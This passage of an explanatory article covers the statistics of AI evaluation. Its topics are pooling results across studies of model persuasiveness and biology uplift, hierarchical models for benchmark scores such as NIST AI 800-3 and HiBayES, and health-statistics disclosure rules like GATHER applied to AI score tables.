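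Medicine also has trial registries. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before they enrol patients, so outsiders can count the registered trials with no reported results. AI evaluation has no comparable registry. The Every Eval Ever database has some of the features it would need, since contributors can't delete a record or quietly overwrite it, according to IBM Research. But outsiders could tell that scores had been withheld only if developers registered each evaluation before running it.

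An AI lab can often run another lab's test on the same model within days, whereas a medical team can't easily repeat a 5,000-patient trial under another team's protocol. If three labs get results as far apart as 10%, 14% and 30%, they would learn more by exchanging protocols than by averaging the results.

### Attempts to pool AI safety results

Few researchers have formally pooled AI safety results. One of the clearest attempts concerns persuasion, which becomes a dangerous capability when people use it for manipulation. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared messages from language models with messages from people. It pooled 12 results from seven eligible papers with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

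The researchers used a random-effects model, which was appropriate because I² was 76%. They did not report a prediction interval in their main results. Their participant numbers and I² imply that τ is about 0.1, which gives a rough prediction interval of −0.2 to 0.25. The average effect is close to zero, but in a new setting the models could be modestly more or less persuasive than people.

Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain the differences between studies with a statistical model of three factors (the AI model, the format and the topic), which accounted for 82% of the variation. This is much weaker evidence than it sounds, because the statistical model estimates six numbers, almost one for each of the seven papers, and each paper has a different combination of the factors. Every GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 result also came from single messages and every Claude result came from conversations,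 so only the GPT-4 studies allow the two formats to be compared on the same AI model.

One of the adjusted estimates is implausible because it makes the GPT-3 group appear more persuasive than the GPT-4 group. The researchers warn that they may have fitted the noise, which is a serious possibility.

Hölbling and colleagues got conflicting answers when they tested for unpublished results. Egger's test found a possible small-study effect (p = 0.018), while trim-and-fill added no studies. They concluded that the risk of publication bias was low, but 12 results are too few to tell. They also had to exclude four papers whose authors didn't supply enough data.

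Changes in the models are a bigger problem for anyone using the average today. The studies cover systems from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the search ended in May 2025. When the researchers added the studies in date order, the average moved from slightly favouring people towards zero. They point out that the studies' formats changed over the same period, so the trend doesn't isolate improvements in the models. The average is a fair summary of those experiments but not an estimate for a model released in late 2026.

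Automation could make such reviews faster, but it makes it easier to overlook whether results are independent. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that extracts results and writes a meta-analysis. Its table of persuasion studies lists one paper, by Schoenegger and colleagues, under two study numbers, with two results under each. An analysis that treated all four results as independent would count that team's methods four times.

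Two prominent biology studies of uplift, the improvement in people's performance from access to a model, show when not to pool results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a laboratory trial in which novices had either language models or only the internet. Among those with models, 5.2% completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those without, and the difference was not significant. Combining the individual tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task (interval 0.74 to 2.62). In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices worked on eight sets of computer-based problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (interval 2.63 to 6.87).

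A fixed-effect average of the two studies would be a 2.8-fold increase, with an interval from 1.9 to 4.1. A random-effects average would be 2.5-fold, with an interval from 0.85 to 7.2. Neither average is useful, because one study measured success in handling real materials and the other measured correct answers on a computer. The difference between their results is more informative than either average, since it suggests that help with biology problems on a screen doesn't translate directly into laboratory skill. Combining tasks within the laboratory trial is easier to defend because all the participants followed one protocol. However, the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data.

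*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies of evaluation and safety but didn't pool their results, because the studies used different judges, threat models and numbers of attempts. It avoided numerical comparisons where those differences changed the quantity being measured, and it didn't treat a high attack success rate as strong evidence when the judge or the number of attempts was unclear. Not pooling was the right decision for such a mixed collection, although a narrower set of studies with the same attack rules could still support an average.

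Many evaluation papers report too little for others to pool their results well. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark papers, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For jailbreaks, *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations and their effect on attack success* (2025) found that only about 5% of the papers it examined used statistical tests to study how attack success rates vary. A meta-analyst can calculate a rough standard error from a rate and the number of prompts, but can't use them to calculate how much results vary between repeated runs or rewordings of the prompts.

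Researchers outside safety have gone further. *LLAMA LIMA* (2026) is a "living" meta-analysis of whether generative AI helps people learn mathematics. It is updated as new studies appear, which suits a field whose products keep changing. It averaged over several selection models and estimated a 27% probability of publication bias. The adjusted effect was 0.50 standard deviations, but its interval ran from 0.00 to 0.72. It also grouped results from the same study, although the software used couldn't handle correlated sampling errors. If persuasion researchers maintained a living meta-analysis too, their average effect would at least stay current as new models are tested.

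### Hierarchical models

Evaluators who have the individual answers can improve on combining published averages by fitting a hierarchical model, which groups answers by question, questions by test and tests by broader subject. Each level has its own average and spread, and the estimates at each level also draw on results from the others. This is the closest working equivalent of a random-effects meta-analysis in AI evaluation.

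The central idea is partial pooling. Suppose a model averages 50% on a family of similar cyber tests, and its true scores on them have a standard deviation of 10 points. On a new test in the family it succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts. That result has a standard error of roughly 15 points, so the new result gets a weight of

10² / (10² + 15²) = 0.31,

and the estimate is 50 + 0.31 × 30, or 59%. After 1,000 attempts with the same success rate, the estimate would be almost 80%. With no attempts at all, it would be 50%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The same formula therefore covers a full run, a partial run and an empty cell, and the uncertainty increases as the data run out.

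Partial pooling usually reduces error, but it can hide a real outlier. If the new test measures an ability that the others don't, the measured 80% may be correct and the pooled 59% far too low. An evaluator who sees such a large adjustment for a dangerous capability should run more attempts.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) applies this family of methods to benchmarks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, published it in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The report distinguishes two things a score can estimate: performance on the exact questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) and performance on all the questions that could have been in it (generalized accuracy).

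Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have very different errors. If a model always answers the same 100 of a test's 200 questions correctly and always fails the other 100, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no sampling error, because a repeat would give the same result. Its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, because another 200 questions might have been easier or harder. An evaluator who imputes the missing results of a partial run has to choose which accuracy to estimate, because an interval for the unrun questions on this test differs from an interval for similar questions elsewhere.

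Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three question-answering benchmarks. They used generalized linear mixed models, which resemble the Rasch model but treat question difficulties as draws from a common distribution. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, this approach gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower intervals. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. For such a pair, a compiler could say that one model did better on the benchmark, but not that it is better at that kind of question.

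The method also separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question, which an average score doesn't show. A group of models scored about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic problems. On the table problems, the models tended to answer a given question the same way each time, but some questions were much harder than others. On the logic problems, their answers to the same question varied more. Repeated runs would help most with the logic problems, and extra questions with the table problems.

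*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general tool from UK AISI: software for hierarchical Bayesian models, aimed partly at expensive agentic tests with fewer than 20 results each. In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated accuracy was 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. Averaging all the answers would give 78%, mainly because the reasoning tests had more questions. HiBayES gave an overall estimate midway between the two accuracies, with a wide interval because they were far apart.

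Evaluators can also use such a model to estimate the effects of test conditions, including different scaffolds. In the notation used earlier, one version would be

log-odds of success = θ − δ + h + g,

where θ and δ are ability and difficulty as before, h is the harness's average effect, and g is the extra effect of that harness on that particular model. The spread of the g values corresponds to τ in a meta-analysis. If it is small, an evaluator can predict a score in an untried harness fairly well. If it is large, the interval for the missing score will be wide, as it should be for Qwen3.8 in OpenCode.

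The method needs enough harnesses and models to estimate that spread, and having only three harnesses is as limiting as having only three labs. When data are scarce, the result also depends on the prior, the range of values the analyst considers plausible beforehand. In the Claude example, Luettgau and colleagues used a prior in which subjects typically differ from their average by no more than about 0.1 in log-odds, or 2.5 percentage points near a score of 50%. The actual gap between coding and reasoning was 1.8 in log-odds. Thousands of answers were enough to outweigh the prior, but ten agentic runs might not be. The researchers recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the data, which is especially important for tests this small.

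One of their decision rules treats two models as equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is risky for safety work. If one model has an interval of 48% to 52% and another, after a handful of runs, has an interval of 20% to 80%, they count as equivalent under this rule, even though little is known about the second model. A safer rule is to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and check whether the interval for the difference between the models falls within that margin in both directions.

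The Bayesian approach helps with thresholds. Luettgau and colleagues point out that a policy with a limit of 25% would treat scores of 24.9% and 25.1% differently, although they are practically the same. A hierarchical model can give the probability that an AI model is above the limit, and policymakers can decide in advance what probability should trigger action.

### Disclosure rules for estimates

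Health agencies also publish tables that mix measurements with estimates. Many countries don't record most deaths and their causes, so agencies estimate maternal mortality there from surveys and patterns in other countries. In 2016 a working group convened by the World Health Organization published GATHER, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting. It is an 18-item checklist for anyone who combines data from several sources to produce health estimates.

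Several of its items apply directly to AI score tables. The second column of the table below covers CAISI's 2026 assessments, and the last covers Anthropic's adaptation of Epoch AI's index.

| GATHER item | CAISI | Epoch AI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify all data sources | Partly: seven benchmarks unnamed in May, older ones named in July | Yes | Partly: most benchmarks are internal |
| Describe every step, with formulas | Partly: formula given, treatment of partial runs missing | Yes | Partly |
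| State which uncertainties the interval covers | Partly: explained for Kimi K3, unclear for DeepSeek V4 Pro | Partly | Partly: names choice of benchmarks as the largest |
| Explain changes from earlier estimates | No, for GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score | Partly: general warning that ratings move | Partly: general warning that ratings move |
| Share the input data in a usable file | No task-level results | Yes | No |

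Epoch AI comes closest to meeting these rules, largely because its inputs are already public. Under GATHER, an organisation may withhold data it can't share, such as CAISI's and Anthropic's private tests, but should describe the data and give a contact. CAISI could publish each model's successes and failures under anonymous task numbers, which would let outsiders repeat the ability calculation without seeing the tasks.

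GATHER also asks publishers to report any evaluation of how well their estimation method performs. For imputed scores, that would be a hold-out test on the same kind of model and benchmark. CAISI chose the one-parameter formula for its "strong predictive performance", which is a start, but its reports don't give an error for predictions from partial runs.

As a simpler safeguard, official statisticians attach codes to individual values. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, puts an "e" beside an estimated figure, a "u" beside one with low reliability and a "b" where a change of method breaks a series. CAISI's footnote on DeepSeek V4's 32% serves the same purpose as an "e". CAISI's change of test suite between May and July would call for a "b", as would MLCommons's new version of its jailbreak benchmark.

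The codes for missing values would be even more useful. SDMX, a data standard shared by Eurostat, the International Monetary Fund and other agencies, has separate codes for data that can't exist, data that exist but weren't collected, and data that were suppressed. Every Eval Ever now lets contributors flag missing settings, according to IBM Research, but most score tables use the same blank or "N/A" whatever the reason. Someone compiling a score table could mark a crashed run or an unsuitable test without help, but only the developer can reliably mark a score as suppressed.
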